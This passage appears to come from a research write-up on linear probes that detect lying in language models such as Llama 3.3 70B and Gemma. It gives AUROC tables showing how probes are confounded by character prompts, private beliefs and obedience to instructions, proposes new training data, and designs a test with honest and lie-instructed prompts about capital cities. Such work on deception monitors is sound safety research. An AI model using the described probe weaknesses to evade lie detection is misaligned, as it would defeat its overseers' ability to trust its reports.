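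They also built separate tests of two other possible confounds. In one, the prompt describes a character called Nora who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and leaves the model free to agree or disagree. In the other, the true answer breaks a formatting rule. If the prompt demands square brackets, for example, "(13)" is the true answer to 7 + 6 and "[11]" is the obedient one. These are the AUROC values for Llama 3.3 70B:

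| What the probe learned from | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Private belief | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Honest and untruthful instructions | 0.92 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Stories with a motive to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
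| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes and no | 0.55 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes and no | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Proposed new training data | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Most of the earlier probes did worse when both answers followed the character's prompt. When von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the assistant's prompt instead, seven of the nine earlier versions did better than with the character's, so the drop wasn't just because one answer had come from a different prompt. On the obedience test, every earlier probe scored below chance except the one for "Are you being deceptive?", which seems to work in reverse on several of the tests.

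The scores in the first row may be low partly because the probe read layer 18 at the last token of the statement. In the role-play study, a similar probe on the same model worked in chat format only in deeper layers. Reading the token that ends the reply instead raised the first score from 0.63 to 0.90.

The proposed fix follows the same logic as adding rival trials. Von Klinski and colleagues started with simple true and false statements in chat format, then added questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, such as "No matter the question, always answer with No" before "Does Oxygen have the symbol O?" They included both possible replies and labelled each as correct or incorrect, so that truth no longer correlates with obedience or likelihood in the training data.

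This probe's success on the obedience test is unsurprising because its training data target that confound. Its improvement on the characters' answers, from 0.89 to 0.98, is better evidence because no characters appeared in training. On the same test, it scored 0.90 with Gemma 3 27B and 0.99 with Gemma 4 31B. It performed worst on fictional worlds, scoring only 0.69 with Gemma 3 for a British wizard from the Harry Potter stories.

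Other confounds probably remain. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on the tests for likelihood, private belief and obedience, but 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt. The study also discarded every question the assistant got wrong, so the new probe could be reading either default belief or truth.

### A test that crosses all four

To identify what a probe reads, a test needs statements on which truth, belief, output and plausibility vary independently. Suppose a model is right about the capitals of France and Australia but believes that Istanbul is the capital of Turkey and Bruges the capital of Belgium. A claim counts as plausible if it names a city that someone who didn't know the answer might guess. Two statements about each country can then cover every combination of truth, belief and plausibility.

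To vary the output, the researcher asks the model whether each statement is true, once with an instruction to answer honestly and once with an instruction to lie. If the model complies, perfect readers of each quantity would give these verdicts:

| Claimed capital | Truth | Belief | Plausibility | Output, honest | Output, lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, France | true | true | true | true | false |
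| Nice, France | false | false | false | false | true |
| Canberra, Australia | true | true | false | true | false |
| Sydney, Australia | false | false | true | false | true |
| Ankara, Turkey | true | false | false | false | true |
| Istanbul, Turkey | false | true | true | true | false |
| Brussels, Belgium | true | false | true | false | true |
| Bruges, Belgium | false | true | false | true | false |

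An ordinary test would resemble the first two rows with an honest prompt, where all four readers are right. Across all 16 combinations of statement and instruction, each has its own pattern. The researcher calculates the probe's AUROC four times, using a different quantity as the label each time:

| What the probe reads | Truth | Belief | Output | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
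| Belief | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Plausibility | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Belief, with plausibility at half the weight | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Output, with belief at half the weight | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Whether the prompt says to lie | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The sixth row resembles a late-layer probe trained only on honest answers. Its AUROC for belief is 1 on the honest prompts and 0 on the lying prompts, so the two kinds of prompt need separate scores as well as a combined one. A probe for the instruction gets 0.5 in every column but would look like a perfect lie detector, because the model lies exactly when the prompt tells it to. Adding by hand the opposite of the reply each prompt asks for, as in the role-play stress test, would separate the instruction from the lie.

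The rarest statements, such as the one about Bruges, are false and sound unlikely, but the model believes them. Researchers could create more by training the model on such claims, provided they confirm without the probe that the model believes them. A real test would need many statements of each kind, rated for plausibility by people who don't know the answers. Repeating the test with random characters before each statement would show whether the pattern holds when the context changes in a way that shouldn't matter.
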